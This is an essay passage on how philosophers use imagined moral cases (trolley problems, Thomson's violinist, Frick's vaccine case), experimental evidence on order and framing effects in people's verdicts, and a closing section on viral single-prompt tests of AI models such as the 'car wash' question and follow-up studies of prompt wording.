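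Wilson discusses an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and we can produce only one kind. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. In Frick's first case, the alternative would protect 999,000 children completely and do nothing for the other 1,000, whom we have already identified from their genes. In his second case, the alternative would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none.

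We should expect about 1,000 deaths from the alternative in both cases. In the second case the exact number depends on chance, but it's very likely to be between 900 and 1,100. The important difference is whether we know in advance who will die. Frick thinks we should reject the alternative when we know, but may choose it when we don't. In the second case, we can tell every child that a tiny risk of death is better for her than a certain limp. We can't say this to the 1,000 children in the first case, who would be certain to die.

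Suppose we agree with Frick about both cases, and a health minister wants to rely on the second one. In the story, all that matters is the children's health, and nobody has a history. In the real world, the children facing the risk might come from a region that the health service has neglected for decades, or the minister might have promised their parents that she would never gamble with their lives. Either fact would change the normative context, and she might then need a much stronger justification for the same 0.1% risk.

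The causal structure could change too. In the story, every child gets the vaccine, but suppose that news of the first deaths leads one family in a hundred to refuse it. About 10,000 unvaccinated children would die, along with 990 of the vaccinated ones, for a total of about 11,000 deaths instead of 1,000. Frick's principle might still be true, but the minister would be wrong to think she faced the choice in his story.

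These problems need different remedies. We can test whether the context matters with more thought experiments, adding features of the real situation to the story one at a time and seeing whether our verdict changes. But to find out how many parents would refuse a vaccine, we need evidence about parents, not another imagined case.

### Five uses of an imagined case

The imagined cases discussed so far have been used as evidence for a principle. Dowding distinguishes five ways philosophers use such cases, and argues that critics should say which use they are objecting to. The table gives one of his examples of each use and describes what a case must do to succeed in it.

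| Use | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrating a claim | G. A. Cohen imagines someone whose legs are paralysed and whose arms hurt when he moves them, to show that egalitarians would want to give him both a wheelchair and painkillers | The reader understands the claim, which has support of its own |
| Drawing an analogy | Judith Jarvis Thomson compares pregnancy to being plugged into a sick violinist | The differences between the two situations don't undermine the verdict |
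| Comparing cases | Philippa Foot contrasts a judge who frames an innocent man with a tram driver who steers towards one person | The proposed difference really explains our different verdicts |
| Testing a theory | Bernard Williams imagines Jim, who must kill one captive or see twenty die | The theory has the implication, and we have good reason to reject it |
| Representing a structure | David Estlund imagines two doctors who can save a patient only together | The target situation has the same structure |

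In Thomson's violinist case, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you unplug yourself in the next nine months. Thomson thinks you may unplug yourself, even though the violinist has a right to life. She uses the case to argue that the premise that a foetus is a person with a right to life isn't enough to show that abortion is wrong. Being kidnapped is like becoming pregnant through rape but not like becoming pregnant through consensual sex, so Thomson invents further cases to deal with that difference. She doesn't draw a general conclusion about abortion from the violinist case alone, which would have been a poor basis for one.

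The trolley problem originated in Foot's comparison of a judge and a tram driver. The judge can prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed, and the driver can steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. Each would kill one person to save several, but only the driver seems justified. Foot argues that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he may kill as few as possible. The judge is choosing between killing someone and failing to save others, and she holds that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

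Thomson tested this explanation by changing the cases. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the trolley by pulling a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he only fails to save five people, so Foot's explanation implies that he must not pull it. Thomson thought that he may. She then imagined a surgeon who could cut up a healthy patient to save five others, who are dying because of something he did to them earlier. Like the driver, he would be killing one person to avoid having killed five, but it still seems wrong. The verdicts stayed the same when Thomson changed whether the alternative was killing five people or letting them die, so she concluded that something else must explain them.

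This is a better way to use pairs than relying on a single pair. Foot's explanation fits her own two cases, and we find the problem only by trying it on other cases. The method isn't foolproof, though. Dowding mentions that Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander, and warns that the order in which philosophers published these variations may have affected our judgments of them.

The doctors in Estlund's example are called Slice and Patch. If Slice operates and Patch doesn't sew the patient up, the patient dies. If Patch sews without an operation, he only causes her pain. Each should do his part if and only if the other will. Dowding writes this as a game in which acting together has a very good payoff, α, doing nothing has a payoff of 0, and acting alone has a negative payoff, β. Anything we can deduce from these payoffs holds in every situation that has them, whether or not it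 involves surgery.

Dowding uses this to limit a proposal by Slavny and colleagues, who suggest treating an imagined case as the hub of a wheel, with the cases we apply it to as the spokes. He thinks their approach works only when we can formalise the structure of the case, as with Slice and Patch. Even then, the structure can leave out facts that affect whom we blame. If nobody operates, we might blame the hospital's administrators for failing to organise the doctors, but another situation with the same payoffs may have no administrators.

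Dowding thinks that how much a case can prove about a general theory depends on what moral theories are like. If they are like mathematics, one good counterexample could refute a theory. If they are more like theories in social science, a case such as Jim's is a strong reason to doubt a theory but doesn't refute it on its own.

### How artificial can a case be?

Kamm defends artificial cases because real ones rarely contain only the features we want to study. Actual deaths are a poor test of whether killing matters in itself, because real killers and bystanders usually also differ in their motives, in what they knew, and in how certain the death was. So we have to invent people like Smith and Jones, who differ only in whether they kill. The lack of realism that critics object to in the bathtub cases is what makes them useful for this purpose.

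Outlandish cases are harder to defend. Thomson, for instance, imagines seeds that drift through the air, take root in your carpet and grow into people, even though you covered your windows with mesh. Dowding asks whether these plants would be people and how they would get on with everyone else. Thomson doesn't say, so two readers may disagree about the case only because they answered such questions differently. Jakob Elster, whom Dowding cites, argues that we can't trust our intuitions when a story is too fantastic.

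An artificial case needn't be fantastic. Rachels leaves out almost everything about Smith and Jones, but we know what baths, children and inheritances are like, so we can fill in the rest without much disagreement. We don't know how to fill in a case about people-seeds, which is a problem of internal validity. Fantastic cases also have a problem of external validity, because features that combine one way in a fantastic world may combine differently in ours.

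Banning fantastic cases altogether would be too strict. If someone claims that a principle holds in every possible situation, a fantastic case is a fair test of it, provided we understand the story well enough to be confident in our verdict. Sometimes we do. For example, most of us can decide whether to unplug the violinist without knowing anything about the medical technology.

### The exchange over the trolley method

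Guy Crain makes a broader attack on the use of imagined cases, which he calls the trolley method, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023). He makes three objections. First, the cases are matters of life and death, so they are no use for everyday questions, such as whether to pass on gossip. Second, they give little detail about the person who has to decide, and readers tend to imagine somebody Western, educated and rich. Third, they present a clear choice between a few options whose results are certain, which isn't how people make moral decisions. Crain does accept, according to PsyPost's *three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy*, that trolley problems have educational and psychological value.

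*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) replies that philosophers use these cases to change particular beliefs, usually by giving a counterexample, and don't intend them as models of ordinary decisions. The paper compares this to a trial of a cancer drug. A doctor can use the trial's results when discussing treatment with a patient, even though the trial doesn't resemble that discussion.

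Their main example is Peter Unger's story about Bob, who has invested his retirement savings in a Bugatti and parked it just beyond the end of a railway siding. Bob sees a train heading for a child trapped on the main track. He could divert it onto the siding, which would destroy the car, but he decides to let the child die. Nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous. Many of the same people believe that giving up a lot of money to help strangers is admirable but never a duty, and they can't consistently believe that if they condemn Bob.

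For counterexamples, this is a convincing answer to Crain's complaint about realism. Few people own a Bugatti, but one case is enough to show that a large financial sacrifice *can* be a duty. The case doesn't show how much of our monthly salary we should give away, because Bob's situation differs from world poverty in the same ways as Singer's pond does. Similarly, a doctor who has read about a drug trial still has to ask whether her own patients are like the people in it.

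Stoner and Swartwood answer the complaint about high stakes by arguing that extreme cases can help us think about ordinary ones, as they do in mathematics. In the Monty Hall problem, there is a prize behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host opens another with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Many people wrongly think switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones after you choose, it seems obvious that you should switch, and this helps people see that they should also switch when there are three.

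The hundred-door example works because the same calculation applies to any number of doors. Your first choice is right one time in three, or one time in a hundred, and switching wins the rest of the time. This assumes that the host knows where the prize is and always opens empty doors. If he had opened ninety-eight doors at random and they happened to be empty, switching wouldn't help, although many people would probably still find it obvious that they should switch. So an extreme case can strengthen a mistaken intuition as well as a correct one, and in ethics we rarely have a calculation we can use to check which has happened.

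They answer the complaint about anonymous agents with a parody. They turn Thomson's surgeon into Sara, a divorced mother of two with student debts and a difficult relationship with her parents, who is wondering whether to murder a bystander for his organs. None of these details affects whether she should. The reply is fair for the surgeon but less convincing for cases in which biography might matter, such as whether someone has a duty to give away her savings. Readers who picture different people in those cases may be judging different cases.

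Stoner and Swartwood agree with Crain that people sometimes abuse imagined cases, and they give a serious example in which a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb and torturing him is the only way to save many innocent people. Many of us would judge that torture is permissible here, which counts against the belief that it is always wrong in principle. Some people have argued from this that governments should have torture available as an option. Walsh (2011) argues in *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* that the legitimacy of a thought experiment depends largely on the argument around it, which has to take into account how much practical problems depend on contingent facts. The argument for a policy of torture fails to do this, because in the story we know that there is a bomb, that this man hid it and that he will tell the truth under torture, while a real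 interrogator would have to guess at all three. A government that allowed torture would also have to train people to do it and trust them to stop.

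## Experiments on how people judge imagined cases

Philosophers who argue from imagined cases often rely on what "we" would say about them. Rachels expected his readers to agree that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and defenders of the trolley method expect nearly everyone to condemn the man who saves his Bugatti. Researchers can test these predictions about people. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) describes a field that uses scientific methods to test these and other empirical claims that come up in philosophy. The field's best-known method is to give participants vignettes based on famous thought experiments and count their answers.

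The philosopher Frank Jackson thought that trying a case on one's students would usually be enough. Sytsma and colleagues explain that an experimenter would have the students fill in separate questionnaires instead of raising their hands, so that they didn't copy each other. The experimenter might also have someone other than the students' own teacher hand out the questionnaires.

### The order of the trolley cases

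The most studied vignettes are a pair of trolley cases. In Switch, Thomson's bystander case, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In Push, you are on a footbridge above the track beside a heavy man, and you can save the five only by pushing him in front of the trolley. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but most people think it is acceptable to pull the switch and wrong to push the man.

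One explanation is the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's body stops the trolley, while in Switch the five would survive even if the side track were empty. However, the two cases aren't perfectly matched, because only Push involves shoving somebody.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of such cases affects people's verdicts. They gave the cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia, who rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Participants who saw Push first were more likely to give both actions the same rating. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment with new participants, half of whom saw a case called Drop in place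 of Push. In Drop, you pull a lever that opens a trapdoor under the man, so you never touch him.

| Participants and cases | Same rating for both, Switch second | Same rating for both, Switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 73% | 54% |
| Other academics, 2012 | 71% | 55% |
| Non-academics, 2012 | 68% | 53% |
| All participants, Push and Switch, 2015 | 45% | 24% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch, 2015 | 70% | 46% |

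The order matters mainly because people's verdicts on Switch change easily. In 2015, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 is neither good nor bad and higher ratings are worse. The rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. So people tend to judge the switch more harshly when they have just condemned pushing the man, but their approval of the switch doesn't stop them from condemning the push afterwards.

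The 2015 paper *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* tested whether expertise and reflection would reduce or remove the effect of the order in which cases are presented. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

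The order effect was no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley cases, or among the 20% who claimed expertise on the trolley problem. Regina Rini had suggested that philosophers with settled views would remember their verdicts, which would mean the effect came from those who had never made up their minds, but this result suggests otherwise. Among professors specialising in ethics, 56% rated the cases the same when Switch came second and 26% when it came first. That gap is bigger than among the other philosophers, though with only 99 ethicists the difference between the groups could be chance. Self-reports of stability aren't ideal evidence, since professors may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable.

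These results describe groups and are compatible with most philosophers having firm views. The 19-point gap among philosophers in 2012 implies that the order made a difference to at least about one in five of them, but it may have made none to the rest. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, whom Sytsma and colleagues cite, doubts that effects of this size are enough to discredit moral intuitions. However, an argument that needs five separate verdicts is more vulnerable than an argument that needs one, because any of the five may be unstable.

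The participants may also have been learning. They rated each case before seeing the next, so someone who saw Push first might have noticed that diverting the trolley also kills a person who would otherwise have lived, and reasonably judged Switch more harshly. This seems less likely for philosophers who had known both cases for years. Even so, we can't tell from the experiment whether Push helps people see Switch clearly or distorts their view of it. If there is one correct verdict on Switch, some participants were wrong, but we can't tell which ones just from knowing that the order influenced them.

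### From unstable verdicts to unstable principles

More worryingly, the order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected which principles they endorsed. At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether killing someone as a means is worse than, better than, or the same as killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first answered "worse", as the doctrine of the double effect holds, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

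The 2015 results did not reproduce this effect, which would be a problem for anyone who derives a principle from a case. That year, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from 2012. The conditions had also changed, since many of the philosophers had seen Drop or had been told to reflect, and a third of them knew about earlier research on philosophers' answers. Only 66 took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. There is therefore good evidence that the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts, but much weaker evidence that it affects their principles.

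### Saving people and letting them die

The wording of a case can matter even more than its position. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain, and Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, so that under Program A 600 people would die. Some got a version about a nuclear accident, with 600 people at risk. Among philosophers, 79% chose Program B when the first problem they saw was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

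The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this may not be a mistake. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, then Program A is better in the first wording. But this explanation predicts that the wording would have the same effect on the second problem a participant sees as on the first. The answers to the second problem were closer to an even split, as if people were trying to be consistent with their first answer.

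Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of effects. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other.

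Across all five scenarios together, framing affected both groups, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Among the individual scenarios, only the version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem had a clear effect on philosophers, while laypeople were also sensitive to the wording about the shark. A fourth scenario tested an earlier finding that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching it, but neither group showed an effect.

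These experiments bear on the expertise defence, which holds that unstable verdicts from laypeople don't matter because philosophers are the experts, just as we wouldn't doubt a proof because untrained people find it confusing. Sytsma and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this defence. People usually become experts through reliable feedback, such as losing a chess game after misjudging a position, and philosophers who misjudge Switch get no such feedback. Horvath and Wiegmann think their results could at most support a piecemeal defence, on which philosophers are less swayed than laypeople by some irrelevant factors but not by others. We would need experiments to find out which factors those are.

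### Do trolley cases resemble other moral situations?

Philosophers invented the trolley cases to test principles, but psychologists have used them to study how moral judgement works in general, which requires the cases to resemble other moral situations in the relevant ways. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 publications in the behavioural sciences since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, including 65 with original experiments. They doubted that results from such strange cases would generalise. Their concern about external validity was whether the same mental processes lie behind verdicts on imagined cases and real decisions, whereas Wilson asked whether a verdict still applies to a real decision.

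Bauman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of realism. An experiment has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if it resembles things that happen in their lives, and psychological realism if it sets off the same mental processes as real situations. The researchers ran small surveys on each kind.

In one study, 84 psychology students read either Push or Switch. Of those who read Push, 63% found it at least a little funny, compared with 33% of those who read Switch. In another, 223 people recruited online rated how realistic several stories were on a seven-point scale. Push scored 3.5 and Switch 3.9, while an older dilemma about a man who might steal a drug to save his dying wife scored 4.8. Short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage were rated even more realistic.

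People with strong moral convictions usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with them. In the third survey, most participants showed no such link when the disagreement was about a trolley case, but those who found the cases fairly realistic did. This suggests that trolley cases fail to engage part of people's moral psychology because they seem unreal, not because they are dilemmas. It doesn't show that people would judge the cases differently if they took them more seriously, since someone can laugh at a story and still judge it carefully.

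Researchers can ask participants whether they believed the story and leave out those who didn't. Joshua Greene and colleagues did this in 2009, excluding 5% of participants in one study and 12% in another. But among those who remained, doubts about whether the action would work still affected their choices. Someone who thinks that a man's body might not stop a trolley is judging a different case from the one described, because the man may die without saving anyone.

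Bauman and colleagues accept that an artificial experiment can be enough to show that something *can* happen (an existence claim). They compare this to research on fruit flies, which taught us a lot about human genes because DNA works in much the same way in both species. Fruit flies would be useless for studying human bones because they have no bones. For a general theory of moral judgement, Bauman and colleagues recommend more realistic trade-offs, such as a hospital's decision about who gets a scarce treatment. This is sensible as long as researchers use several different trade-offs, because a theory built entirely on hospital cases could also fail to generalise.

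### Shocking one mouse to spare five

A more direct way to check an imagined case is to make it real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, did this with students at Ghent University in Belgium. The students first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, each came alone to a laboratory and saw an electric shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Then the timer started. No mouse got a shock, but the students didn't know that. The experiment put 192 students in this situation, while another 83 only read a description of it and said whether they would press the button.

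Students who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to do nothing to help the five mice as students who faced it for real. The real choice also came with a countdown and an experimenter in the room, so the groups differed in more than whether the choice was real. But real emergencies also tend to involve time pressure and other people, so these differences matter less if we only want to know whether hypothetical answers predict behaviour well.

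The second finding was that students' answers to the ten dilemmas didn't predict what they did with the real button. The answers did predict how much doubt and discomfort they felt about it. In the smaller group, the same ten dilemmas did predict what students said they would do about the imaginary mice. It is tempting to conclude that dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. However, Evans and Brandt pointed out in a commentary that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. (The same caution applies to Horvath and Wiegmann's shark, where the wording had a significant effect only on laypeople.)

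Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, conceded that their study of 275 students couldn't settle this, because it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. They still think it gives good evidence that hypothetical answers are a poor guide to real choices, because the larger group was big enough to reveal an association as strong as the one in the smaller group.

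Others objected to the choice of mice or to the claim of novelty. Colman, Gold and Pulford noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems in 2014 and 2015. In one of their experiments, participants' decisions affected how many donated meals children would get. Bostyn and Roets replied that taking away part of a gift isn't the same as inflicting pain on a creature in front of you. Both sides may be right, in which case there is no single "real-life trolley problem" to compare with the imagined one.

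Roets and a larger team later replaced the mice with people. According to *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), an early version of their paper, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive painful electric shocks and redirecting the shock to a third. The harm was minor but real, and all three people were working with the researchers. The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. The most striking result of the mouse experiment therefore didn't carry over to human victims, and anyone who had cited it as proof that answers to trolley problems don't predict behaviour was generalising from one case.

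Participants in the new experiment had to choose twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mainly to share the pain fairly. Someone who shocked the one person in the first round might then think it was the other two people's turn to be shocked. An ordinary trolley problem can't reveal this concern for fairness because it happens only once and the victims die.

These results don't directly show what people think is *right*. A student who froze in front of the button might believe that she should have pressed it. People's failure to act as they ought to in a laboratory is a serious objection to a psychologist who uses an imagined case to predict behaviour, but not much of an objection to a philosopher who uses the same case to find out what we ought to do.

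### When somebody else writes the vignette

A researcher who wants to test a general claim has to turn it into particular stories, and can usually do so in many ways. Research on free will shows how much the choice of story can affect the results. Sytsma and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Eddy Nahmias and others tested whether ordinary people think free will is possible in a deterministic universe, one in which earlier events completely fix everything that happens. Participants read about somebody in such a universe who does something specific, such as stealing a necklace, and most said he acted of his own free will. A year later, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to give the opposite answer when the description is abstract. Either experiment alone would have suggested a simple answer about what people think of free will.

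Similarly, in the trolley experiments, when Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same, while 46% rated Drop and Switch the same. Replacing a shove with a trapdoor changed the result about as much as reversing the order of the cases. The doctrine of the double effect treats Push and Drop alike, because in both the man's death is a means to saving the five. A researcher who had tested only one of them would have got a misleading idea of how closely people's verdicts follow the doctrine.

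In 2020, Justin Landy and colleagues gave several research teams the same questions, some of them about moral judgement, and each team designed its own materials without seeing the others'. Materials designed for the same question produced different effects, sometimes in opposite directions. All the materials were reasonable attempts to test the same idea, so a journal could easily have published any one of them as the only test of it.

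If a thousand people read one vignette, researchers learn precisely how people like them judge that vignette, but they still have only one test case. To learn how people judge other cases, researchers also have to vary the vignettes and treat them as a second sample, alongside the participants.

### Machery's case against unusual cases

In 2017 the philosopher Edouard Machery concluded from such experiments that philosophers should mostly stop relying on verdicts about imagined cases. He argued that the cases philosophers like best have features that impair our judgement. They describe unusual situations, which we have little practice in judging. They separate things that normally go together. For instance, violence usually does more harm than good, but in Push it saves four lives overall. They also include vivid details that may sway us despite being irrelevant to the philosophical question.

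Machery's argument is awkward for defenders of matched pairs. Kamm invented artificial cases because real ones rarely separate the features she wants to study. If Machery is right, separating those features makes a case informative but also makes our verdict on it less reliable.

It also gives Machery an answer to the objection that experimenters have tested only a small share of philosophers' cases, and didn't pick them at random, so we have no reason to distrust the rest. He can reply that the untested cases have the same disturbing features. This is the right sort of reason for generalising, like the chemical facts that let us trust one sample of bismuth. But the evidence that these particular features make judgements unreliable isn't very strong. Gettier's story about the coins is contrived, and it separates justified true belief from knowledge, yet later studies failed to confirm that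 the intuition about it varies between cultures. Tversky and Kahneman's problem is a fairly ordinary question about public health, and it produced the largest effect on philosophers in any of the experiments described here.

Early studies suggested that philosophical intuitions vary a great deal, both between groups of people and between situations. Joshua Knobe reviewed the evidence in 2019 and 2021 and argued that later research shows intuitions to be surprisingly stable in both respects. Stephen Stich and Machery replied in 2023 that he had understated the variation in the literature.

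This disagreement is partly about what kind of claim the critics need. Sytsma and colleagues explain that the challenge to philosophers' use of intuitions arguably requires only that some cases show troubling variation, because we can't tell without testing whether the next case will be one of them. This is an existence claim, and the trolley experiments are enough to establish it. But how worried we should be about an untested case depends on how common such variation is, which is a rate claim. It would be reasonable to go on trusting our verdicts until somebody found a problem if one case in fifty varied, but not if half of them did.

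We don't have a good estimate of how often judgements of an imagined case vary between groups. Between 2017 and early 2023, eight philosophy journals published 171 articles with quantitative experiments of this kind, and 35 of them compared the judgements of different groups, such as cultures or genders. Twenty found differences, thirteen found none, and two had mixed results. These results may overstate how often judgements vary across all cases, because researchers tend to compare groups when they expect a difference, and a difference is easier to publish.

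If a verdict is stable, a philosopher has some assurance that it doesn't depend on an accident, such as which case she read first. But even a perfect estimate of stability wouldn't show which verdicts are correct. When people in two countries disagree about a case, one group may be right, or neither, and even when everyone agrees, they may all share the same mistake.

### From the participants to people in general

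Experimental philosophers also generalise from their participants to everyone else. Of the 171 articles, 119 gave the participants' country or region, and in 82% of those, all the participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, which contain about 12% of the world's population. Yet 70% of all the articles contained at least one conclusion that went beyond the population sampled, often in the form "people think that...".

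A broad conclusion can be justified if there is reason to think the participants are like everyone else in the relevant way. But 61% of the articles didn't discuss this, and about three quarters of those drew broad conclusions anyway. The articles with broad conclusions didn't have significantly larger or more diverse samples than the others. They got more citations on average, though the correlation was weak.

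The 70% figure is a little harsh, because one sweeping sentence was enough for an article to count, even if it stated its limits elsewhere. Many readers probably take "people" to mean people like the participants. If so, it is odd that 39% of the articles discussed limits on how far their results generalise, and odder that most of these still drew broad conclusions. One said that its results couldn't be generalised because its sample was entirely American, then claimed new evidence that "people" find free will incompatible with determinism. Answers from Americans do support a claim about everyone, but only slightly, just as black ravens slightly support the claim that all birds are black.

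## Single prompts that became public tests of AI

People who use AI models also draw broad conclusions from small samples, sometimes from one question. A few of these questions have become famous because anyone can try them and the mistakes are funny. We can treat a famous prompt the way doctors treat a case report about a single patient who fell ill after taking a new drug. One such case can't establish how common the reaction is, or even whether the drug caused it, but it can be a good reason to investigate. Researchers have investigated two famous prompts, one about a car wash and one about a pelican.

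### The car wash question

In February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted that he had asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, although he needed to have the car there to wash it. The post spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media thought the answers confirmed that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

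A few days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) reported a larger test for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many AI models. Each of the 53 models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave mixed answers.

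The first run was misleading about several of the models. GLM-4.7 answered wrongly on that run but correctly on six of the next ten, while Sonar answered correctly and then got all ten wrong. On the first run, Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the later runs it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

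Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question through an online service, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Only seven of the models did better. But more than a quarter of the people chose to walk, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason, since some of them probably clicked without thinking.

### Which instructions help?

Heejin Jo came across the question while testing InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate gives a language model a set of instructions along with each question. InterviewMate answered "drive" while other chatbots recommended walking, and Jo wanted to know which of its instructions had caused the difference.

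*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested six sets of instructions on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs of each. One instruction told the model to use STAR, a formula for answering interview questions, by writing down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another gave the model facts about the user, including that her car was parked in her driveway.

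| Instructions | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Expert adviser, with facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Expert adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Expert adviser, with STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with some further background | 20 of 20 |

Jo's explanation is that a language model's answer depends on what it has already written. In all 17 successes with STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as something the person had to do, and then recommended walking. The explanation fits these results well, although a model that was already going to answer correctly might also tend to describe the task in terms of the car.

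The effect of STAR is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gains could be. Jo credits the facts about the user with ten percentage points on top of STAR and the further background with another five, which are gains of two runs and one run. Even a gap as large as 17 successes against 20 would arise by chance more than one time in five if the two sets of instructions were equally good.

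Less than two weeks later, Jo (2026) published a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, because InterviewMate had started giving inconsistent answers to the question. Given the short STAR instructions, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended driving on all 20 runs of one test and all 100 runs of a second. But InterviewMate's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, with STAR somewhere in the middle. With that prompt, the same model recommended driving on 0 of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

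Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. One response began with "Short answer: Walk". Its STAR steps then established that the car had to be there, and it ended by telling the user to drive. This explanation is plausible, but the short and long prompts differ in dozens of ways. Testing whether "Lead with specifics" was to blame would require removing only that line from the prompt.

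The follow-up also corrected the story that had started the research. Jo couldn't reproduce InterviewMate's original "drive" answer and now thinks it probably had nothing to do with STAR. The anecdote still led to a useful discovery about STAR.

### Right answers without the right reason

Sonar's argument about calories shows that a model can choose to drive without considering where the car is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that this makes a correct answer ambiguous. The model may have realised that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may favour driving whatever the errand. To tell which, we can ask about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the first question should recommend walking.

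Li and colleagues tested seven models that anyone can download, which let them measure how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The right answer depends on the distance for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, so a model that accounts for this should favour driving to the car wash about equally at every distance.

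None of the models behaved like this. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only shifted their preference somewhat towards driving. Six of the seven favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, so on the original question it would have looked like the only model that had understood. But its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. These results aren't conclusive, since someone who knows that the car has to be there might still be more confident about driving when the car wash is far away.

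To test more situations, the researchers wrote 100 matched pairs in which a small edit reverses the right answer, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Ten models answered both versions of each pair seven times. All ten allowed for an obstacle that wasn't there more often than they overlooked a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked an obstacle, so it would have come first in an ordinary test that used only the versions with an obstacle. It came fourth when both versions counted, because it allowed for a nonexistent obstacle 18% of the time. The people who checked the pairs did this 10% of the time, though that figure is a little low because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of them agreed.

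The viral post did reveal a real weakness. As a group, the ten models did worst in situations like the car wash, where something has to come along on the trip. They got these right 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type of obstacle. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

### Why SaliTrap gives no everyday failure rate

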